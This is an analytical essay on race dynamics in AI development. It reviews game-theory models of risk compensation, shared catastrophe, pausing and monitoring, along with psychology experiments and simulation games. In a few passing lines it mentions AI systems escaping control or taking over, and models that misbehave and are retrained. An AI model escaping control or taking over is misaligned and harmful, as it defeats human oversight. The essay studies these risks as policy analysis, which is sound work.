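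When k = 1 and S is 1, the laboratory deploys nothing and survival is certain. The chance of survival falls to 61% when S is 2 and 47% when S is 4. More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely here because it makes the technology worth using. Early aviation followed the same pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Later improvements did make each flight much safer, since there is little to gain from flying a plane recklessly.

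Risk compensation can therefore occur without race pressure, and a company that releases a stronger model after a safety advance may not be responding to a rival. But the single laboratory does gain from accepting the extra danger. Its expected payoff rises from 1 to about 1.9 as S goes from 1 to 4, while the two rivals in the earlier example take the same risk as before and are no better off.

### Why enmity changes the effect

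In the two-rival example, safety technology starts to reduce risk when A exceeds 1 + 2/e, where e is the level of enmity. The threshold is 3 at full enmity but 5 at an enmity of 0.5, because less hostile rivals have more caution to give up, though they still run less risk overall.

Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model, where states choose between a powerful and a cautious version of a technology. We can work through the values in one of their examples for two states that are level in the race. At an enmity of 0.3, if the powerful version carries a 22% risk of disaster per attempt, both states use the cautious version, and the race has about a 9% chance of ending in disaster. If engineers reduce the 22% to 19%, both states switch to the powerful version, and the overall chance rises to about 20%. The powerful version's risk would have to fall to about 8% to bring the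 overall chance back down to about 9%.

At an enmity of 0.6, the states would have used the powerful version anyway, so the same improvement lowers the overall chance of disaster from about 23% to 20%. Safety research is therefore more reliably helpful between bitter enemies, because they were not holding back to begin with.

Stafford and colleagues suggest autonomous weapons as a possible case. Major militaries have refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade them to field these weapons while serious dangers remained. Stafford and colleagues argue that researchers could sometimes do more good by delaying publication until a safety method is much better, or by working on the less powerful version so that states prefer it. But if states deploy the powerful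 version anyway, delay leaves them without the smaller safety improvement.

### Cheaper computing power

Developers can also respond badly to progress unrelated to safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies what happens when the price of computing power changes. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance grows with the amount used for it raised to the power β. The odds of avoiding a disaster grow with the amount used for safety raised to the power α, and shrink in proportion to performance raised to the power −θ. When θ is high, more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

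If cheaper computing power leads a developer to double its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds fall by 16% when θ is 1.5 but rise by 19% when θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, a higher price for computing power improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on chips could therefore make AI more dangerous if extra computing power improves safety more than extra performance reduces it.

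The paper also finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without losing. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, so the winner has no further reason to pursue performance. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk. If a government subsidizes a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival, the rival may cut corners to keep up, and the more careful developer may be unable to offset the added risk.

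Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they used a program that repeatedly adjusted each developer's spending in response to the other's until neither wanted to change. They tested each claim at a finite number of parameter values. They describe their results as robust observations about the model and acknowledge that these are not strict proofs.

### How much of this applies to AI

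Modeling Cooperation calls a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because in their model it requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding the winner. The choice of formula greatly affects the risk. In the two-rival example, the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of p to p′. If they depended only on the difference between p and p′, as in the contest formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues, then with full enmity, a decisiveness of 2 and no ceiling, the risk would be 1 − 1/A. Doubling A from 2 to 4 would raise the risk from one half to three quarters. Nobody knows which formula better describes a race between AI developers, so the example's exact one-third risk deserves little weight.

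The two-rival example leaves out that some safety work also makes a product sell better. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe. Competition among those companies generally leads to more investment in safety. But safety work that improves performance can also raise the ceiling. In the two-rival example, if the advance that takes A from 3 to 6 also raises the ceiling from 1 to 1.5, the risk falls only to one quarter. If it raises the ceiling to 2, the risk doesn't fall.

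Developers may not weigh safety against performance as finely as the models assume. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* cautions that they do not necessarily choose precautions by comparing the safety gained with the performance lost. For example, a company with a fixed safety budget would get more safety from a better method and would not speed up.

The effect of safety research also depends on where a laboratory gets the chips for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that taking them from capability research slows the laboratory's progress, which gives safety knowledge time to build up. Taking them from customers does not slow progress in this way.

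Two recent race models suggest that safety work can still reduce risk when rivals respond by racing faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories as AI increasingly automates its own development. In an illustrative scenario, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, reduces this to 53.6%. Gan's equations imply that it would have fallen to about 46% if the laboratories had kept capability research at its old share, so going faster appears to cancel roughly a quarter of the benefit. A common limit on speed reduces the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

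In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), faster safety progress encourages restraint. Two firms risk disaster only when the more advanced one goes beyond what current safety knowledge can make safe. If safety knowledge grows faster, firms can advance faster without passing that limit, so they give up less by holding back. This result requires a completely safe speed, which the two-rival example lacks. If the danger is low enough, though, firms may race even when safety advances almost as fast as they do.

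Direct evidence from AI is scarce. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests one possible case, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide its training. The method makes models more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Confirming this would require evidence of what companies would have released without the method, which the essay does not present.

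A reader replied to the essay that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", and that companies were not holding back much for safety. Its author largely agreed but thought this might change. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, and other industry leaders supported the idea. If companies slow down because they fear their systems, a safety breakthrough could lead them to speed up again.

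### Whether safety research can put reckless developers ahead

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay from 2026, argues that safety research can raise the chance of catastrophe by a different mechanism. It has four premises:

- Laboratories with more capable AI improve it faster.
- Cautious laboratories develop more slowly than reckless ones.
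- Reckless laboratories are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong policy work, cautious laboratories will adopt more of the new safety standards than reckless ones.

When researchers show that more safeguards are necessary, cautious laboratories add them and fall behind. Investment and AI-assisted research then widen the gap until a reckless laboratory leads the field.

Safety tests could raise the overall risk of disaster if they slow a cautious laboratory too much. Suppose a cautious and a reckless laboratory are equally likely to win a race. The risk of disaster is 10% if the cautious one wins and 40% if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 25%. New tests reduce the cautious laboratory's risk to 5% but delay its work. If its chance of winning falls to 30%, the overall risk rises to 29.5%. If its chance falls only to 45%, the overall risk drops to about 24%. The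 tests reduce the overall risk only if the cautious laboratory's chance of winning stays above about 43%.

The essay concedes that it may overstate how much caution disadvantages a laboratory. Researchers could make tests cheap, or reckless laboratories could adopt some of them. Customers and investors might favour safer companies, and an unsafe laboratory might lose time recovering from its own failures. The essay describes the premise that caution slows development as probably its weakest.

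This argument also conflicts with risk compensation, in which a safety advance makes the developers who adopt it go faster. The two claims seem to apply to different kinds of research. A technique that is easy to adopt and makes powerful systems less dangerous encourages developers to speed up, while a demanding test slows down whoever uses it. The essay proposes spending much more on policy and advocacy so that reckless laboratories must meet the same standards. If tests were mandatory, careful laboratories would not fall behind by running them, but a national law would not bind a foreign rival.

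The reader who raised the point about restraint also defended safety research on the grounds that much of it helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are. This makes it less likely that one of them presses ahead because it alone thinks the danger is small.

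## Models of whether a worse shared catastrophe slows a race

Economists who have modelled races to build AI that could destroy every competitor disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would slow the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that mutual restraint becomes stable when the shared harm from hasty development outweighs the advantage of being first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan finds that the size of a shared loss has no effect on the decision to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that firms race when the hazard is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between.

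Most of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes a rival will do when the other side holds back.

### How a shared loss cancels out

Suppose two states could each deploy AGI today. The first to deploy wins a prize worth 100 if it avoids a disaster. The chance of disaster is 20% whichever state deploys, and each state loses 1,000 if one happens.

A state that deploys first has an 80% chance of a prize worth 100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If it waits and the rival deploys, it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −200. If neither deploys, both get 0.

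Both states would prefer that nobody deployed. But a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy expects −120 if it deploys first and −200 if it doesn't, so it deploys first. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the payoffs become −1,920 and −2,000. The gap is still 80, the expected value of the prize. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Tan's full model adds a cost of deployment, I, and a share of the prize for the loser, S. If π is the chance that the technology is safe, a state deploys once the prize is worth more than

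I / [(1 − 2S)π].

The size of the disaster, D, does not appear. But deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

If deployment costs 10, the loser gets nothing and π is 0.8, states deploy for any prize above 12.5, although the gamble is worth taking only above 262.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found firms racing when the expected value was negative. With a loss of 10,000, the upper limit of the region rises to 2,512.5, which Tan describes as a widening. The lower limit stays at 12.5, so states are no quicker to deploy than before, but they are making a worse bet when they do.

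The probability of disaster affects the decision in this model. Raising it from 20% to 60% doubles the lower limit to 25, but that would stop a state only if the prize were small compared with the cost of deployment.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not strike can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of −200, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* presents the same argument to a policy audience, claiming that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. However, the contrast depends on Tan's assumption that a nuclear rival holds its fire if left alone, while an AGI rival deploys regardless. A state certain of an imminent nuclear attack would also gain little safety by waiting.

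### What breaks the cancellation

The loss cancels only if the danger is the same whoever deploys and if waiting doesn't change what the rival does. The table shows what happens when either condition fails.

| Outcome | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The state deploys first, at 20% risk | −120 | −1,920 |
| The rival deploys, at 20% risk | −200 | −2,000 |
| The rival deploys, at 10% risk | −100 | −1,000 |
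| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

If the rival's disaster chance is only 10%, waiting is worth −100, which is better than deploying. In this case, a larger loss deters deployment more, because the gap in favour of waiting grows from 20 to 920. The rival's risk might be lower because its engineers are more careful, or because it isn't ready and will have done more safety research by the time it deploys. Tan assumes that research time makes AGI safer, but compares deploying with letting the rival deploy at the same moment. If the rival needed another year, and a year of research halved the risk, the state would do better to wait.

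A worse catastrophe makes a state more eager to deploy, however, if it considers itself safer than its rival. If it puts the rival's risk at 30%, waiting is worth −300 with the smaller loss and −3,000 with the larger one, and the advantage of deploying first grows from 180 to 1,080. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in how the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have justified taking part in the race. Two rivals can both reason this way, although at most one of them can be the safer one.

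Restraint is also better if the rival would stop in response, since 0 is better than −120. If the state thinks the rival will stop with probability q, waiting is worth −200 × (1 − q), which is better than −120 once q is above 40%. With a loss of 10,000, q only has to be above 4%. The size of the catastrophe therefore makes no difference if the rival is certain to go ahead, but it matters a great deal if there is a small chance that the rival will stop.

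A cost that falls only on the state that deploys also would not cancel out. In this example, a penalty of 400 for causing a disaster would remove the advantage of going first. Nobody could collect it after global ruin, so Tan suggests that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Sharing the prize equally would also remove the advantage of going first. Gan finds a similar effect if every laboratory immediately publishes its advances, because none can then get ahead.

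### When restraint and racing are both stable

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. Developing it first is worth A, and coming second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c.

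Suppose A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2. The table gives a country's expected payoff.

| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country at baseline pace | 50 | 20 − c |
| Country accelerates | 80 − c | 50 − c |

If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates gains 30 and loses c. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when c is above 30, or in general when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B). This threshold is the increase in the country's chance of winning multiplied by what winning adds, so it is less than the full first-mover advantage.

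If the rival accelerates, both options include c, so it cancels, and accelerating is better by 30 however large c is. The right-hand column therefore already contains Tan's result. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that they describe countries before a race has begun, whereas *Strategic Preemption* describes a race already under way. But Abraham and colleagues' model also implies that a race under way can continue at any level of danger, because a larger catastrophe gives neither country a reason to slow down alone, though it gives both more reason to slow down together.

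That conclusion assumes that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues say future work could change. Suppose the shared cost is 400 if one country accelerates and 500 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival then gets −380 at the baseline pace and −450 if it accelerates, so it slows down even without an agreement. A higher cost when both accelerate seems more realistic if either country's system could escape control.

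Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works better when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because there is more time to carry it out, but each country must be able to detect that the other has accelerated.

Rivals may also differ in how severe a potential catastrophe must be before they choose to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) extends this model to countries with unequal capabilities and finds cases in which the leader would rationally pause while the laggard would still prefer to race. In Root's model, new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the race less stable, while an accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

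### A safety threshold and a choice of speed

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can choose any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time, rather than choosing once between going ahead and waiting. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

The *safety threshold* is the limit of what current safety knowledge can make safe, and it rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Once the more advanced firm is above the threshold, disaster can strike at any moment. The rate at which it strikes, called the *hazard*, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. During a pause, the danger continues until the threshold catches up with the firm's existing system.

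In one model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. In *pacing*, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader chooses its best response to that. A leader at the threshold may advance at speed g until the follower catches up. A leader above it may pause at once, or race a little further and then pause. When the firms are level, they stay at the threshold, or pause if they are slightly above it.

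In one example, a leader that is already above the threshold keeps racing briefly, then pauses. The follower catches up with the leader before the threshold rises to the leader's level. Both firms then wait for safety research before advancing together.

The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race. This is the extra profit growth when both race instead of keeping to the threshold, and it more than compensates them for the danger.
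- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not. This is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races.

(The hazard here is an average that gives the same value of racing as the actual, possibly rising, hazard.)

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and the discount rate Fudenberg and Koh use, each of two level firms can expect profits worth 0.40 times its current annual rate if both pace forever, and about 0.345 times if both race, counting one unit of the model's time as a year. Racing can still persist. In a similar case with one firm slightly ahead, the leader would get 0.345 by racing throughout and 0.340 by slowing until its rival caught up and then racing again.

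At a hazard above 1, the leader gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. The follower's system is still below the threshold, so the leader alone determines the danger. Slowing makes the shared disaster less likely, so the disaster doesn't cancel out of the leader's decision. But if the firms are level, a firm that slows while its rival races doesn't change the danger, and the disaster cancels out again.

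A high hazard does not always lead the firms to hold back. If safety research is far behind, they race on even under the pacing strategy, because pausing until it catches up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued exposure to disaster. This matters for a race already under way, because the longer it has gone on, the further safety research may have fallen behind.

Fudenberg and Koh also vary how likely a disaster is, whereas Tan's cancellation concerns how severe it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society.

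### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often have internal models more advanced than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L, during which a rival cannot see a firm's latest progress. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

Pacing is unstable at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and stable at any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing is stable only up to a maximum lag. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.6, the formulas give a maximum lag of about 0.09 units of time, compared with about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison shows that rivals who face a greater danger can cooperate despite more secrecy. Outside evaluators who track a company's internal models could also help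 by shortening the lag.

### Observation, reversibility and response

Monitoring matters even more if a firm cannot restart after stopping, the case Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study in *Racing to Ruin*. If firms immediately see when a rival stops, they never go beyond a certain level of technology, and that level falls as the hazard rises. Each firm knows that once it stops there, its rival will notice and prefer to stop too.

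If the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. In one example, endless racing becomes self-sustaining once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, although the firms might still manage to stop. Doubling the hazard in the formula raises that threshold to 35. Here too, a more dangerous technology makes restraint possible with poorer monitoring.

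Better monitoring can also backfire. If each firm fears that its rival will never stop, quick confirmation lets it keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped. In an example where each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, an agreement to stop together can hold if confirmation takes longer than about 2.3 units of time on average. If it takes less than about 0.56, a firm can be willing to stop first. With average delays in between, only racing is stable.

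Tan also expects monitoring to have mixed effects. A leader that can verify its rival is far behind has time for safety work, but a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreed between the United States and China and finds that the pause lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

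Whether there is still time to respond matters more than whether the race has begun. Tan's model leaves no such time, because deployment is irreversible and ends the game. It therefore fits the final decision to release a system that could take over or give its owner lasting dominance. The years of development before that are closer to the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, since a company can pause a training programme, see what its rivals do and start again.

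In Gan's model of three laboratories, when one slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused. Their statements suggest that they see restraint as a coordination problem, but don't show that either would pause first.

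### Whether smaller disasters would deter

Some people who work on AI governance hope for a *warning shot*, an event that causes less than existential harm but convinces people of the larger danger. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* explains that the idea is appealing because many people are waiting for more evidence, and the harm from current AI is very different from what they might face later.

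Tan predicts that such an event would not slow the race by itself, because it would raise estimates of D, which cancels out, and leave the prize unchanged. It could speed up competitors who think they are safer than their rivals. Tan makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to bring in liability rules or prize-sharing.

The prediction follows if people learn only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. But an accident could also change their estimate of how likely one is, and the effect would then depend on whose accident it was. In the earlier example, suppose a state has an accident in its own laboratory and raises its estimate of its own risk from 20% to 30%, while still putting the rival's at 20%. Deploying is now worth −230 and waiting −200, so it waits. If the accident happened in the rival's laboratory and the state instead raised its estimate of the rival's risk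 to 30%, waiting would be worth −300 and deploying −120, so it would have a stronger reason than before to deploy first.

A public accident could also persuade each side that the other is frightened enough to stop. With a loss of 1,000, the state will wait only if it thinks this is at least 40% likely. An accident might achieve that if both governments investigated it openly, but not if a government concealed it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that raised both firms' estimates of the hazard above the lower cutoff would make pacing possible, though the firms might still fail to coordinate on it.

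There is also a practical reason for doubt. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that society is not prepared to make full use of such warnings. When a model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. An accident handled this way might not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

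## Experiments on remote dangers and on falling behind

Most race models assume that competitors give a possible disaster its full weight when they decide whether to go ahead. Psychologists have found that people often don't, and that the error depends on how they learned about the danger.

### Weighing a disaster that has never happened

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their odds. The other half saw only two buttons on a screen, and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before choosing one to play for money.

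In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. The two groups also differed on the other five problems, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

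One reason is that people stop sampling early. Students typically pressed about 15 times, or seven times per button, and seven presses leave a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome with 10% odds. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also relied more on recent samples. The second half of their samples predicted 75% of their final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

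Psychologists disagree about how much of this underweighting is a bias. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report that Fox and Hadar attribute it to sampling error, meaning that people correctly weigh what they saw but saw too little. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error does not fully explain it. The answer makes little difference for a disaster that has never happened, because nobody has experienced one, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave no survivors to learn from it.

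The students who read the odds made the opposite error, acting as if rare events were more likely than they were. Hertwig and colleagues compare parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine with doctors who have given it many times and rarely seen harm. An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs end harmlessly is in the doctor's position, while a minister reading a first report on loss of control is in the parent's and might give the danger too much weight. That effect may not last. When people know the odds but also choose repeatedly and see the results, they tend at first to choose a sure loss of 1 over a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, then switch to the gamble within about five rounds.

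Meanwhile, a rival releases new models every few months. According to Hertwig and colleagues, people who learn from experience tend to give common events too much weight, since these are more likely to have happened recently. An official who follows AI through the news could therefore overestimate the rival and underestimate the risk of disaster. This extrapolates a long way from an experiment in which people pressed buttons, but it would explain why officials pay less attention to warnings about an unprecedented danger than to reports of a competitor's latest success.

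### What half the weight does to the risk accepted

Suppose officials go ahead whenever the danger, as they weigh it, is no more than their tolerated risk T. If the true chance of disaster is p and they give it a fraction λ of its proper weight, they go ahead when λp ≤ T. The highest true risk they accept is therefore

T/λ, up to a maximum of 1.

At half weight (λ = 0.5), this is 2T. In the opening example, with an even chance of winning after a delay and moderate enmity, the tolerated risk was 0.30. Officials who gave the danger half its weight would go ahead at a true risk of 0.60, believing they had kept to 0.30.

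They might also discount the chance that the rival causes a disaster. Halving that chance from 20% to 10% makes losing the race look less dangerous, so the tolerated risk falls to 0.275 and the true risk they accept is 0.55. Discounting every disaster equally is therefore slightly less harmful than discounting only one's own.

The experiment shows that many students gave the loss too little weight, but not how large the discount is. A student who cares only about average winnings will take the 10% chance of losing 32 if they treat it as anything below 3/32, or about 9.4%, so a small error would have been enough to produce the result. For AI, λ could be close to 1 among people who work on safety and close to zero among officials who regard the subject as science fiction.

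### Motivated reasoning

People may also underrate a danger because they want to go ahead. In *motivated reasoning*, people look harder for arguments that support the conclusion they want than for arguments against it. A government that badly wants to beat a rival has a motive to believe that its own system is safe.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants advised the American president in a crisis. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Participants who played down threats to humanity relative to the threat of falling behind recommended obstructing China or speeding up American work. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American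 lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

Participants may have played down the danger because they wanted to race, or they may equally have judged the danger first and chosen a policy to match. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling a randomly chosen half of a group that a rival has almost built a technology, then asking everyone how dangerous the technology is. If the half told about the rival gave lower estimates, the news would have changed their beliefs about the danger as well as their willingness to accept it. The RAND exercises had no such comparison, because China's programme was part of the scenario in all six runs.

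### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han displayed each player's risk on the screen, which left little room for wishful thinking. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against another participant's.

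In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points each round: 1 each if both moved safely, 2 each if both moved unsafely, and 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if they chose different moves.

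Only players who won or tied a race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had moved unsafely half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules, and the share of moves after the first round that were unsafe.

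| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move, rival always safe | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90%, a pair who always moved unsafely could expect to lose nearly everything. But a single unsafe move in nine rounds carried only a 10% risk and turned a tie into a win. The temptation to make one unsafe move was therefore strong in every group, even for a player who calculated carefully.

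### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured by their choice of gamble in a preliminary task, would influence how often they moved unsafely. But the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically, and attitudes to risk did not predict people's choices.

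The first failure also counts against the model behind the experiment, which Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, developed. In the model, unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones and lose everything with probability p. If the prize far outweighs all other earnings, a developer's average earnings per unit of time are proportional to:

- 1/2 if both developers are safe
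- s(1 − p)/2 if both are unsafe
- s(1 − p) for an unsafe developer against a safe one, who gets nothing.

Everyone is better off if all develop safely when p is above 1 − 1/s. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects 3s(1 − p)/4 from being unsafe and 1/4 from being safe. It therefore prefers safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe development spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off.

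A maximum risk of 60% falls inside that range and 90% lies above it, so the model predicts a switch to safe play between the two, but this did not happen. The length of the experimental race did not depend on the players' speed, and allowing for this lowers the range's upper limit to about 66%, which is still between the two groups' maximum risks. Players seem to have reacted much less sharply to the size of the risk than the model predicts.

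Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing these results. Its players made more unsafe moves than those in the other groups, and in a simple comparison the difference is statistically significant. However, 69% of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer significant.

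Their main findings come from exploratory analyses, which they chose after the predictions had failed. These cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. The odds that a player would move unsafely were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move, depending on the regression. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later, although this link weakened when the regressions included other factors.

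Players' response to a rival is the most robust of these findings, but it is weaker in a separate analysis of the preregistered type, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of a player moving unsafely by only about 1.3, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

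The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe play has even weaker support. In the regression that supports it best, when both players had just moved safely, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about 26%. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the players' first moves are excluded. But after a player's own unsafe move, being further ahead made another unsafe move slightly more likely. In simpler regressions, which estimate a single effect for race position, players who were further ahead were also slightly more likely to move unsafely. One likely reason is that unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leader was often the player more willing to take risks.

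### Private risk and shared risk

A setback in this experiment harmed only the player who suffered it. Participants had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness except that it might help the rival win, and they could not protect anyone else by being careful. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence on how people behave when one competitor's mistake would ruin both.

Han and colleagues calculate that their results would not change if competitors shared the setback. But players did not respond to private risk as the model predicts, so it is a poor guide to how they would respond to shared risk. Sharing the setback could make players more careful because they dislike harming others, or less careful because a player who expects the rival to cause a disaster anyway gains less from avoiding one.

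Every participant also had a rival. Testing whether competition itself makes people accept more danger would require a group that earned the same rewards for speed, at the same risk, but had no rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept the competition constant and varied only the maximum risk. Their results show how people respond to different moments within a race, but not whether being in a race makes them reckless.

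### Tournaments

Fernández Domingos and Han reviewed decades of economic research on risk-taking in contests and concluded that people often take more risk when doing so improves their relative performance, when they have little chance of winning, and when the winner takes a larger share of the prize.

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. Suppose a player is 2 points behind with one turn left, and the leader has finished. A safe move always adds 1 point, while a risky move has a one-in-five chance of adding 4 points and otherwise adds nothing. The safe move is better on average but can't win, so a player who cares only about first place should take the risk. With a 2-point lead, the same player would have no reason to take it. The laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model has the same incentives, and deploys an inferior system because caution means certain defeat.

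Risk-taking in contests also varies with the rules, the contestant's current rank, gender, and whether the person won or lost earlier rounds. A contestant in last place usually has little left to lose, but a country that is second in AI still has its population, territory and economy, all of which a shared catastrophe would destroy. Tournament results should therefore apply best to national leaders with high enmity, who regard losing the race as close to ruin.

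### Simulation games

In the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising*, a reckless team can ruin the outcome for everyone. Players form four teams, two governments and two technology companies, usually from the United States and China. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research between projects, openly or in secret. When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy and any one of their systems is unsafe, the game ends badly for everyone.

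In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games that three of them ran between 2020 and 2024. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the deploying team the choice to wait. No team delayed because of safety concerns. Company teams spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

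Ignorance cannot explain this, because players who understood the danger, including some who worked to reduce it, still went ahead once they had a role and an opponent. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

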